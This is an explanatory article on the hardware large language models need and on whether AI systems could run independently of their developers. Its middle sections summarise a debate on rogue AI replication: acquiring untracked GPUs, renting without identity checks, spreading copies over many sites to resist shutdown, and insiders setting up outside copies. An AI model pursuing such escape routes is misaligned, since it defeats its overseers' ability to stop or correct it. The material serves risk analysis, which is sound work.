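# Hardware that can host large AI models, and whether it would let AI systems run independently of their developers

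## What running a large model requires, and what independence means

Large AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, run on specialised computers, most of them in data centres. A model can act only while such a machine is running it. Whether an AI system could keep running against its developer's wishes therefore depends partly on which machines can run a large model, how many exist, who controls them and who maintains them. The answer also depends on what "independent" means, since a system can be beyond its developer's control and still rely entirely on whoever pays for its electricity.

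### A model as a file

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each connection between one layer and the next has a number attached, and these numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

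The developer ends up with a file. Mistral Small 4, which the French company Mistral AI published in March 2026, has 119 billion parameters. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, gave its size on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as 242 gigabytes. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 238 gigabytes. A file of that size fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

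Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and it does not change the model file. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) describe the weights as frozen during inference. A copy therefore works as well as the original, and use does not degrade it. Anything an AI system accumulates while it works, such as notes or records of earlier sessions, normally goes into separate storage.

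The file can also be made smaller through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits but loses some quality. In their survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) describe methods that reach three or four bits per weight with little loss of accuracy. At four bits, the weights of Mistral Small 4 would take up about 60 gigabytes.

### How a model produces text

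Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The chip runs these numbers through the model's layers in order, multiplying them by the weights in each layer. One pass through all the layers produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes.

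The work has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all of the user's text at once, and the amount of arithmetic it can do per second is usually the limit. In the second, decode, the chip produces new tokens one at a time, and memory becomes the limit. Patel and Singh explain that the chip has to fetch large blocks of weights from memory, use them for a single token, and then fetch them again for the next, while its arithmetic units sit idle. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second, therefore usually determines how fast one user gets text.

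A company with many customers can reduce this problem by processing several conversations together, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. An agent that runs one copy of a model for its own use gets this benefit only if it has enough work to keep many tasks running in parallel.

Besides the weights, the machine needs memory for the text it is processing. It keeps some intermediate results for each token it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Engineers call this store the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result in it), and it grows in proportion to the length of the text. Patel and Singh calculate that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, needs 140 gigabytes for its weights, and that its cache would take 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000.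 The cache adds little when a chatbot answers a short question, but it can become a large part of the memory needed when a system works through a long task with all its earlier steps still in the text.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which part of the network consists of many blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral Small 4*, lists 128 experts, of which 4 are active per token, and about 6 billion of the model's 119 billion parameters are used for each token. This reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. A chip can therefore be easily fast enough to run such a model but have far too little memory to hold it.

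### Chips, electricity and connections

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). They do many multiplications at once, and the leading ones sit beside high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive. According to Ma and Patterson, a single 48-gigabyte stack of this memory delivers about 1,640 gigabytes per second, while a 64-gigabyte module of ordinary computer memory delivers about 51. A computer with plenty of cheap memory may therefore be able to hold a large model but produce text from it very slowly.

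The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has also widened. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's chips at one standard kind of arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

The memory a model needs determines the minimum hardware that can run it. When the weights do not fit on one chip, several chips have to split them and exchange intermediate results for every token. These messages are small and frequent, so delay matters more than the volume of data, and chips in the same rack work better than chips connected over the internet.

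An accelerator running at full load needs roughly a kilowatt of power. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing for AI, compares this to the draw of a microwave oven that is always on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the chips that the main designers have delivered, estimates that the rest of a data centre roughly doubles the figure. Eight chips with their share of the overheads would therefore need about 16 kilowatts, more than an ordinary wall socket can supply.

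An internet connection is the easiest of these requirements to meet, and inference does not need one, because a machine that holds the weights can produce text offline. A system does need a connection to use that text elsewhere, such as to take on a task, use a website or receive a payment.

Since chips differ widely in power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. The unit is convenient for adding up the world's computing power, but it measures only theoretical arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, which determines whether a model fits on a machine and how fast it then runs. In 2026 Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance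 Index, which includes memory and the communication between chips. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's overview of its work on the subject, puts one year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold by the new index, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power by the older measure.

### Agents that call a model and agents that run one

A model by itself only turns input into output. To make an AI agent, a developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and adds software that passes the result of each action back to the model and requests the next step. This software, called scaffolding, needs so little computing power that almost any machine can run it. The model needs much more, so how much an agent relies on its developer depends mostly on where the model runs.

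The model usually runs on the developer's servers. The agent sends each request over the internet to an application programming interface (API), a service through which one program can use another, and receives the model's output. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control, points out that an API-backed agent can operate from a consumer laptop. One of its examples is Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. It runs on the user's machine and works directly on the user's files, but all of its reasoning takes place on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic closed the account, the laptop would still hold the scaffolding, files and logs, but the agent would stop because the model's weights were never on the laptop and could not be rebuilt from what was there.

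An agent might hold accounts with several providers so that no single one could end its work. Bollinger and colleagues take this possibility seriously because customers can currently buy inference under a pseudonym. But if the second provider offers only its own model, only the agent's notes and some scaffolding survive the closing of the first account, and they are now attached to a different model. It is debatable whether that is the same system, and it still runs only as long as some provider keeps selling it inference.

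A self-hosted agent runs its own copy of the weights on a machine that the agent or its operator controls. Bollinger and colleagues observe that when everything runs locally, there is no billing relationship and no third party can see what the agent is doing. The developer has no account to close. However, someone has to provide all of the memory, bandwidth and power that the developer's data centre supplies to an API-backed agent. Renting accelerators from a cloud company falls in between, because the model's developer cannot switch off the rented server, but the cloud company can, and it also bills the customer.

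A self-hosted system also needs weights. One source is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. In practice, the developer has to publish a little more than the weights. The definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the network's design and enough code to run it. Once people have downloaded these files, the developer cannot delete their copies.

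The other source is a copy of a closed model that has left its developer without permission, through theft, a leak or the model's own actions. Running such a copy is unauthorised deployment, which means running any copy of a model without its developer's approval, even on the developer's own hardware.

An agent that reaches its model through an API cannot take that model with it by creating new weights. Training a comparable model from scratch would require the money and chips of a leading developer. Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", is far cheaper, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can spread capabilities even from closed models. But distillation produces a different model, and in the cheap cases the student starts as an existing model whose weights someone already has.

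### Hosting, financial and industrial independence

An AI system has hosting independence if it runs on hardware that its developer cannot switch off. This is common and usually lawful. For example, if a company downloads Mistral Small 4 and installs it on its own servers, Mistral AI cannot shut down that copy. A system with hosting independence may still depend heavily on people other than its developer. In this example, the company pays for the servers and electricity, so the copy does not need to earn money. The copy also does nothing to maintain the servers, and the company can shut it down at any time.

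Financial independence means that a system earns enough to pay for the hardware it runs on. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent, one that generates five million tokens of output a day, costs around $75 a day. If such an agent ran through a developer's API and sold $100 of programming work a day, it would cover its API charges, but the developer could still end it by revoking its access. Conversely, an agent could be outside its developer's control without any income if it ran on someone else's machines without paying for them.

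Industrial independence, the most demanding of the three kinds, means that AI systems can power, repair and replace their hardware without human labour. A hypothetical developer could have its power stations, data centres and chip factories run entirely by robots under its AI system's direction, while still owning and paying for everything and keeping a working off switch. The system would have industrial independence but neither of the other kinds. Actual chip production is very far from this. Epoch AI describes a supply chain in which TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, three other firms supply most of the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML can build the lithography machines.

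How quickly the lack of each would affect a system varies widely. A developer can cut off an API-backed agent in seconds. A self-hosted agent on rented servers might last until a bill goes unpaid. A system with its own machines and a steady income could run longer, until parts began to fail. AI hardware generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI, though the exact figure is disputed. A copy that can run for a month without its developer's consent may therefore be a serious problem for that month without being evidence that AI systems could do without human industry.

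## Four views on whether hardware keeps AI systems dependent

People who disagree about whether hardware keeps AI systems dependent often mean different things by independence. Some argue that there are so many untracked chips that nobody could find and stop every copy of a capable system. Others reply that chips are scarce and few firms sell them, so an unapproved system would stay small. A third group considers ownership irrelevant, because an AI system can do a great deal on machines its developer owns. A fourth would not call any AI system independent while humans make its chips and electricity.

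### Chips that nobody tracks

Much of the argument over scattered and scarce chips took place in one discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. Segerie (2024) started it on 31 May 2024 with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. He argued that the forum's readers were neglecting the danger of autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI system copies itself to new machines, obtains what it needs to run there and adjusts when people try to stop it. He thought the world was approaching a point of no return, and he wanted a non-proliferation treaty as a first step.

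He gave the example of a GPU that costs $1 an hour to rent. A system that steadily earns more than that per GPU can use the surplus to rent another, and then another, so the number of copies grows exponentially until something limits it. He expected the number to level off at some point, but he thought removing every copy would cost far too much, since one remaining copy could start the spread again.

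Wijk, a researcher at METR (which tests what AI systems can do on their own), defended a narrower claim in the comments. He assumed an AI system that already has money and is about as capable as a human. It would then have to get GPUs, set them up and maintain them (unless it rented from a cloud company), and avoid the people trying to shut it down.

Wijk argued that untracked GPUs are spread around the world, including gaming cards such as Nvidia's 4090 and data-centre chips such as the H100. He wrote that he could buy or rent them from many sellers with hardly any identity checks. Another commenter reported renting three machines with eight H100s each the week before, without any check at all. An AI system could also pay people to buy hardware for it. Wijk concluded that keeping such a system from acquiring any GPUs would take an absurd effort in a world like the present one. If the United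 States and its allies started confiscating gaming cards, other countries might adopt looser rules, perhaps to attract engineers frustrated by the new controls.

He thought housing the chips was a smaller problem. Some colocation operators, which rent out space and power for customers' own machines, ask few questions, and a single installation could fit in an ordinary office building. He imagined dozens or hundreds of separate groups of machines, so that closing one would not necessarily lead the authorities to the others. He compared this to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments have found very hard to eliminate even with large resources. He concluded that a roughly human-level AI system might be hard to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried.

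The word "completely" matters because denying a system every chip would require governments to close almost every route to hardware, while the system needs only one. The comparison with insurgents is weaker, because an insurgent can live among other people and eat what they eat, whereas a machine with eight accelerators needs a large and steady supply of electricity while it runs. A dormant copy needs no electricity, though, and somebody could restart it years later. Stopping every running copy and destroying every stored one are separate tasks, and the second may well be impossible for a model whose weights many people have downloaded.

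Wijk conceded that the world could shut rogue systems out of most of the GPU supply, and he did not claim that they could get 5% of all GPUs or as many as a well-resourced company. He expected their position to get worse over time, as manufacturers and sellers handled newer and better chips with more care. He agreed that it would be surprising if rogue systems could compete with organisations that had many more GPUs, unless something slowed the legitimate developers down. He did not think that the skills needed to survive would by themselves let a system seize power or do major damage. He also said that mediocre agents copying themselves until they caused a disaster was not the scenario people should concentrate on.

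Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes a much stronger claim about systems of the same ability. It argues that AI systems with no more than human capabilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. Wijk's untracked chips could not support a population that large. It would need either the hardware that companies had already given it or an industry of its own.

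### A model spread over twenty machines

One commenter in the discussion considered whether a very large model could run outside a specialised data centre, and guessed that the weights of a future model might take up 5 terabytes at four bits each. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so the weights alone would need about eight such machines. The commenter suggested 8 to 12 machines and thought ordinary network connections between them might be enough.

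Wijk worked through a larger case. He assumed a mixture-of-experts model of about 10 terabytes at eight bits per weight, or roughly 10 trillion parameters, with a quarter of them active for each token. He split it over 20 machines with eight H100s each. Each machine holds some of the layers, runs them and passes the intermediate result to the next machine. That result is a list of 32,768 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes per token at one byte each.

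A connection of 1 gigabyte per second can carry about 30,000 such lists per second, which Wijk halved to 15,000 to be realistic. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, so the model needs 5 trillion operations per token, or 250 billion on each of the 20 machines. At 15,000 tokens per second, each machine would do 3.75 quadrillion operations per second, which he estimated at 20 to 25% of its capacity. The model would therefore run, though the network would leave most of the machines' arithmetic capacity idle.

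He called the result borderline, something that "probably works but not obviously". The result is worse for a model that uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token, because the chips then do less arithmetic for each list the network carries. The 15,000 tokens per second is a total across many tasks running in parallel. Any single task would run slowly, because each token has to pass through all 20 machines in turn.

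The estimate supports Wijk's case in one way, since it suggests that a huge model could run without the expensive networking that joins chips in a large data centre. But the model's size weakens the rest of his argument. Twenty such machines hold 160 H100s and would need about 320 kilowatts. It is easy to imagine a model that fits on one machine running in an unremarkable office room, but much harder to imagine this one doing so, unless its operator spreads the machines over several sites and accepts more delay.

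### Scarcity and competition

A critic in the same discussion thought Segerie's scenario was overrated for any system short of superintelligence. An escaped AI system would have to operate at the edges of society and evade constant attempts to find it. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less computing power. If it grew large enough to spend a lot of money, it would have to fool the police and everyone else who investigates large, unexplained spending.

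When others pointed out that a system could get money through crime, the critic granted that this would be hard to prevent but thought it would be relatively easy to stop the system from paying for computing power. This is plausible, because anyone who wants several hundred accelerators has to buy or rent them from a limited number of sellers and cloud companies, which governments can regulate, while a fraudster can choose among millions of victims, most of them poorly protected. The critic added that a system would be easier to detect if more copies of it were at work.

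A shortage of chips makes this argument stronger. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reported that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% as demand for Anthropic's models and for open-weight models caused a rush to rent the cloud companies' chips. When many customers want a chip, its owner can choose among them. The owner also loses more money if someone uses the chip without paying, and so has more reason to watch for unpaid use. But a shortage does not stop a buyer who can pay the market price, and it gives small owners a reason to rent out hardware that used to sit idle.

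Another commenter made an economic argument that would apply even if nobody enforced any rules. Long before an AI system can run a business alone, companies will run similar systems lawfully, keep the profits and rent more computing power. Competition between them should push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing power it uses. A fugitive system would have to match that price while also paying to stay hidden, so it would have no surplus to fund its growth. This directly challenges Segerie's picture, in which the income from one GPU pays for the next. The argument assumes that the fugitive sells the same kind of work and pays for its hardware. A system that made its money from crime or used other people's machines without paying would avoid this price competition or the hardware costs, though it would draw more attention.

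The combined argument of these replies is that an unapproved system could be kept small and would fall further behind every year, even if some copies were never found. Its weakest premise is that outsiders could be kept from buying or renting computing power. One participant doubted this because governments would have to control every purchase and rental of an eight-H100 machine, which is ordinary business equipment.

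The same participant worried most about what would happen if governments decided to slow AI development because the newest systems looked dangerous. Rogue systems would ignore the slowdown while companies obeyed it, so competition would no longer keep the rogue systems behind. The critic answered that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue systems. The participant thought this would reduce the risk, but that cutting them off entirely might be harder than the slowdown itself. They guessed that powerful rogue systems would make a serious attempt at slowing down about 20% less likely to work. Nobody in the exchange offered a calculation behind that number, and it is best read as a statement of how much the participant cared about the problem.

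### Why ownership may not matter

The critic also objected that escaped systems are the wrong ones to worry about. While a few escaped copies tried to keep running on stolen or rented machines, people would be deliberately running millions of others, some on very sensitive work such as developing the next generation of AI. If those systems had bad aims, they would already have excellent hardware paid for by someone else.

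Wijk had suggested that a safety test could rest on survival skills, because a model that clearly could not avoid being shut down in the wild would be very unlikely to pose a threat. One respondent replied that developers might give AI systems extensive access inside the company with very few controls, so a model that could not survive independently could still cause serious problems there. Wijk agreed that he had claimed too much and limited his point to rogue systems operating independently, excluding cases such as sabotage from within the developer.

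The argument depends on leading developers having far more of the best hardware than an escaped copy of a model could hope to collect. Their models already run on that hardware, so a copy that left would lose most of its computing power. It would also lose access to the company's code and research and to the people who rely on its work. An AI system that wanted influence might therefore do better to stay, and controls on who can buy chips would not stop it from seeking influence there.

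80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives career advice and interviews AI researchers. Its broadcast *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes METR's conclusion that models could start small unauthorised deployments at all four AI companies METR studied. The presenter adds that AI companies are an attractive target for a rogue system because they hold so much computing power.

An agent that buys inference from outside providers is in much the same position. In both cases, the agent can keep running as long as the company running the model doesn't notice it or has reasons to let it continue. How long the agent lasts then depends little on hardware and much more on monitoring, access rules and commercial incentives.

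This view is convincing about harm, because a system can do damage within hours on a machine that it will never control. It is less convincing about persistence, because people who discover a misbehaving system inside a company know which servers to turn off. Wijk's question about a system spread across many owners' machines does not apply in that case. However, if a copy used its position inside the company to set up other copies outside, it would need hardware there.

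### Dependence on human industry

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Wijk's colleague Cotra proposed a much more demanding standard, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She was tired of arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived, and suggested watching for this milestone instead. She considered it plausible within five to ten years.

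*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, gives the idea more detail. If every human died of a plague, a self-sufficient AI population would keep its power stations running and repair whatever broke. It would also have to expand, which means mining quartz, refining it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips. No AI system can do this today, and Cotra guessed that the present population of AI systems depends on the work of tens of millions of people. By this standard, a copy running on hidden servers is about as dependent as one in its developer's data centre, since both need chips and electricity that people produce.

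Cotra cares about self-sufficiency, though it is a late milestone, because of the risk of human extinction. An AI system that killed everyone while it still needed people would destroy its own means of survival, so self-sufficiency seems to be required for causing extinction. This applies only to systems that aim to keep existing, and it does not rule out a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working.

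Cotra and Lee disagreed mostly about when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate was 50 years. Cotra believes robots need better control software more than better bodies, and she expects progress in AI to provide it. Lee has reported on delivery robots and self-driving cars, and has seen machines that worked well in demonstrations take many years to spread. He expects cost, wear and repair to hold humanoid robots back long after someone builds a good one.

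In a forum post collected on the page *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, Wijk asked whether existing robots were too clumsy for many of the steps in making more robots, in which case reaching useful numbers might take a decade or longer. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that software had probably been the main obstacle. He thought a robot could be good enough for factory and construction work even if it was slow, wore out after a year and needed frequent charging. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* presents the shortage of workers as the critical constraint on physical production, because factories can make more machines but not more people. If AI systems could do the thinking that production requires, that constraint would disappear, and they might stop depending on human industry sooner than past growth suggests.

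Cotra suspects that milestones between full dependence and full self-sufficiency will matter more for policy than full self-sufficiency itself. She asked Lee about a world in which millions of robots do most of the physical work and a thousand unskilled people do the rest, directed by an AI system through cameras and earpieces they wear. Lee could picture people working this way a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thought the work would take many more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered. If an essential mineral comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, even if robots do 99% of the work there.

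The number of people matters because an AI system can need human labour without needing human permission. In the plague example everybody disappears at once, but ordinarily the people who run a power station don't know which programs use the electricity, and they would keep working even if a fugitive AI system was using it. Tens of millions of people could cut such a system off, but only if they knew about it and acted together, and they would have to avoid shutting down everything else on the same supply. Cotra noted that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI system might manage with a small group that it had coerced or won over. So dependence on industry limits how long AI systems could last without people, but it gives people much less control over what a particular system does this year.

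### Where the views fit together

Suppose an AI system has left its developer and runs on 160 H100s in several rented rooms, paid for with its own money. Wijk could say that the authorities might never be sure they had found every copy. His critic could say that 160 chips are a trivial number and that the system is falling further behind the companies every month. Someone more worried about AI inside those companies could point out that copies there have better hardware and access to more important work. Cotra could add that the arrangement would end if people stopped making chips and electricity. All four statements could be true of this system at once.

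The four views are compatible because they concern different degrees of independence. Wijk describes hosting independence on a small scale and assumes the money is available. His critic mostly asks whether the system could earn enough to grow, which is a matter of financial independence and competition. People who think ownership is irrelevant are describing systems with neither hosting nor financial independence, and Cotra is describing industrial independence. A reader can accept that a rogue AI system would be hard to eliminate and still expect it to remain weak. A reader can also consistently think that AI systems will need human industry for another 50 years and that one of them could do great harm next year.

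Some factual disagreements remain after the terms are clarified. Wijk and his critic make opposite predictions about whether governments could stop a determined buyer from getting chips. The critic expects a slowdown in AI development to come with strong controls on rogue systems, but other participants do not. Cotra's and Lee's estimates of when machines could replace human labour differ by decades. Most of these disagreements depend on five questions.

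### The disputed questions

The number of places that can host a capable model depends on how much hardware it needs. If a useful model fits on a gaming computer, the supply that Wijk describes is enormous, and controls on data-centre chips miss most of it. Far fewer places can host a model that needs 20 machines with eight H100s each. These requirements change over time, as developers fit more ability into smaller models while the best models keep growing. An escaped model that seems formidable today may be unremarkable in two years, even if its abilities stay the same.

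How widely that hardware is spread depends less on the total number of chips than on how many are outside the largest companies, in groups big enough to hold a model. A million gaming cards in a million homes are of little use to a system that needs many chips with fast connections between them, but they would suit a small model very well.

An AI system might not be able to pay for the hardware it needs. Segerie's exponential growth requires income above the rental price, and competition from lawful businesses may remove that margin. The system could get around this through theft, credit from a human partner or access that a company has granted, but it would then depend on something new, such as not being noticed or the partner's goodwill.

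Hardware that is easy to buy may still be easy to trace, because sellers keep records and large installations draw a lot of power. But governments would have to use that information, and a few uncooperative countries might be enough to keep a small population of rogue systems running, though probably not to let it rival a large company.

The last question is whether the system could replace its hardware as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Wijk expected new chips to become harder for rogue systems to get, which would leave them with an ageing stock. Cotra's more basic question is about the people who make the chips. If hardware lasts for years and old chips remain easy to buy, a system could keep running for a long time without an industry of its own, but it would still depend on hardware that humans had made.

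## How much hardware a capable model needs

Two short calculations largely determine how much hardware a model needs. One gives the memory required to hold the model, and the other gives the maximum speed at which a machine could produce text for a single user. Both work for any model whose size is public, such as one Mistral AI released in October 2026.

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, uses 52 billion of them for each token and can process up to a million tokens at once, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gave a figure of 49 billion active parameters for the preview, three weeks before the release. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral AI, told Journal du Net that published weights are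 hard to withdraw, and presented this as a selling point.

Mistral Large 4 is a strong model but not one of the best. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reported that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can finish tasks by typing commands into a terminal. That is one point ahead of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China. Mistral Large 4 ranked only fifth among open-weight models on a general index of ability, and its preview version trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a software development test.

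### Memory for the weights

The memory a model needs is

**memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache**

At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take up 1,050 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they should take up half that. Dividing the size of the weights by the memory of one chip and rounding up gives the smallest number of chips that could hold them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, has 288 gigabytes, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm.

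| Storage format | Size of the weights | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,100 GB | 27 | 8 |
| 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 14 | 4 |
| 4 bits, in theory | 525 GB | 7 | 2 |
| 4 bits, released file | about 610 GB | 8 | 3 |

The last row uses the size Lautier gave for the compressed file, or about 4.6 bits per parameter. A four-bit file can average more than four bits per parameter because the format also stores scaling factors, and developers often keep sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. The extra bits raise the number of chips needed here, since seven 80-gigabyte chips hold 560 gigabytes and two 288-gigabyte chips hold 576, and the actual file is larger than either.

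People usually buy or rent these chips in servers of four or eight. According to Lautier, Mistral AI asks for four B200 or B300 chips to run the 4-bit version, while news.at noted that all the examples in the model's documentation use eight GPUs. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) also lists an eight-GPU server with over a terabyte of GPU memory as the requirement. These recommendations fit the table. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results, lists 180 gigabytes of memory for the B200 and 270 for each B300 in an eight-chip server. Four B200s hold 720 gigabytes, enough for the 4-bit file, and eight hold 1,440, enough for the 8-bit weights.

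Running a model also takes more memory than its weights occupy. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024) lists 297 gigabytes of GPU memory for an older model with 123 billion parameters at 16 bits, about a fifth more than the weights alone. With the same margin, the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would need about 1,260 gigabytes. Nvidia's *Support Matrix* lists 141 gigabytes for each H200, so a server with eight has 1,128. It could load the weights, but with less spare memory than Mistral AI allowed for the earlier model.

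### Memory for a long task

The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design as well as the length of the text. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the cache's size per token as the number of layers, times the combined length of the keys and values in each layer, times the bytes per number. Its figures are about 360 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 2 and about 60 for DeepSeek-V3, which stores keys and values in compressed form.

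Newer designs may need even less memory per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reported that a server with eight B300s could cache about 43 million tokens while running DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 22 million on a server with eight B200s. Both servers held the same weights, so the B300 server's roughly 720 gigabytes of extra memory must account for the extra 21 million tokens, which is about 34 kilobytes per token.

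*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays the pattern of real coding sessions, based on 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input, and one request in a hundred contained more than 675,000. The median answer was 413 tokens. The sessions come from one company and one kind of work, and other agents may need much less text, but they are a better guide to how much text an agent processes than the short questions people ask a chatbot.

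At 34 kilobytes per token, the median request needs a cache of 3 gigabytes and the very long one needs 23. At 360 kilobytes per token, as in Mistral Large 2, they need 32 and 243 gigabytes. An older server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 30 after loading the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4. That would be enough for almost any agent task with the smaller cache, but too little for even the median request with the larger one. Anyone who has downloaded the model can work out its cache size per token from the network description included with the weights.

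Software can also move part of the cache to the server's ordinary memory. This helps a single agent more than a host serving many users. When SemiAnalysis tried it on H200 servers, delays became unreasonably long as the number of users grew.

### What 4-bit weights cost in quality

The model needs four chips if the 4-bit version is good enough, and eight if it isn't. The loss of accuracy on standard tests can be very small. Nvidia's benchmark page lists results for servers that had to reach at least 99% of the 16-bit model's accuracy, and Patel and Singh also found little loss at three or four bits in their survey.

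But 4-bit weights can reduce performance on long texts. Mistral AI reported a drop on texts longer than 64,000 tokens in its notes to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the 4-bit version of its previous large model, and advised people to use the 8-bit weights instead. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has the same warning and recommends four B200s for the 4-bit version and eight H200s for the 8-bit one. Mistral AI also tells users of the much smaller Mistral Small 4 to expect lower performance on long texts at 4 bits.

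The median request in the AgentX runs was well above 64,000 tokens, so an agent doing that kind of work would spend most of its time in the range where Mistral AI advised against 4-bit weights for Large 3. This is a reason to treat about 1,050 gigabytes, rather than 610, as the requirement for an agent that has to work reliably for hours. The evidence is thin, though, because Mistral AI did not say how large the drop was, and Large 4 may be less affected.

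More extreme compression makes the file much smaller. Lautier listed versions by the company Unsloth that take up 302 to 378 gigabytes at 2 bits and 233 gigabytes at 1 bit. These would fit in the memory of the largest desktop Macs, but nobody had publicly measured how much quality they lose. If a 2-bit version could still finish long tasks, hosting the model would no longer require a data-centre server.

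### The speed limit for one user

The second calculation concerns speed. Because the chips have to read the active weights and the cache again for every token, one user's speed has an upper limit:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter + cache read)**

Mistral Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter, a machine must read 26 gigabytes to generate each token. A machine that reads 0.8 terabytes per second, which is fast for a consumer computer, can generate at most about 31 tokens per second. If all 1.05 trillion parameters were active, the limit would be 1.5 tokens per second. A model of this size is therefore usable on such a machine only because of its mixture-of-experts design, and only if the machine has enough memory.

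A long text lowers the limit. If the machine has to read the whole cache for every token it generates, the median agent request reduces the limit to about 28 tokens per second when the cache takes 34 kilobytes per token, and to about 14 when it takes 360 kilobytes. Bollinger and colleagues' highly active agent produces five million tokens a day, an average of 58 per second, so this machine could do at best roughly half of that agent's work.

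Data-centre chips have far more bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the total for eight B200s at 64 terabytes per second, which would allow about 2,460 tokens per second with the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4. Actual speeds are much lower. SemiAnalysis tested GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, on a server with eight B200s. At 8 bits, GLM-5 has to read 42 gigabytes per token, which limits it to about 1,520 tokens per second. With special software that serves only one request at a time, it reached 340 tokens per second after an input of 8,000 tokens and 494 after an input of 1,000. The best result with conventional software at 8 bits was 136 tokens per second.

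The main obstacle at these speeds is the delay when chips exchange results. They do this several times per layer, and each exchange takes some microseconds. In Erdil's model, the time per token is the total exchange time plus the time for either reading memory or doing arithmetic, whichever is longer. Adding chips shortens the reading because each chip reads less, but it lengthens the exchanges, so beyond some number of chips, adding another slows token generation.

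Erdil calculated this point for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, with 8-bit weights and a small second model that drafts tokens for the large one to check. Speed peaked at 215 tokens per second with 14 chips. An AI system could not speed up a single line of thought simply by adding H100s beyond 14, though it could use them to run more lines of thought in parallel.

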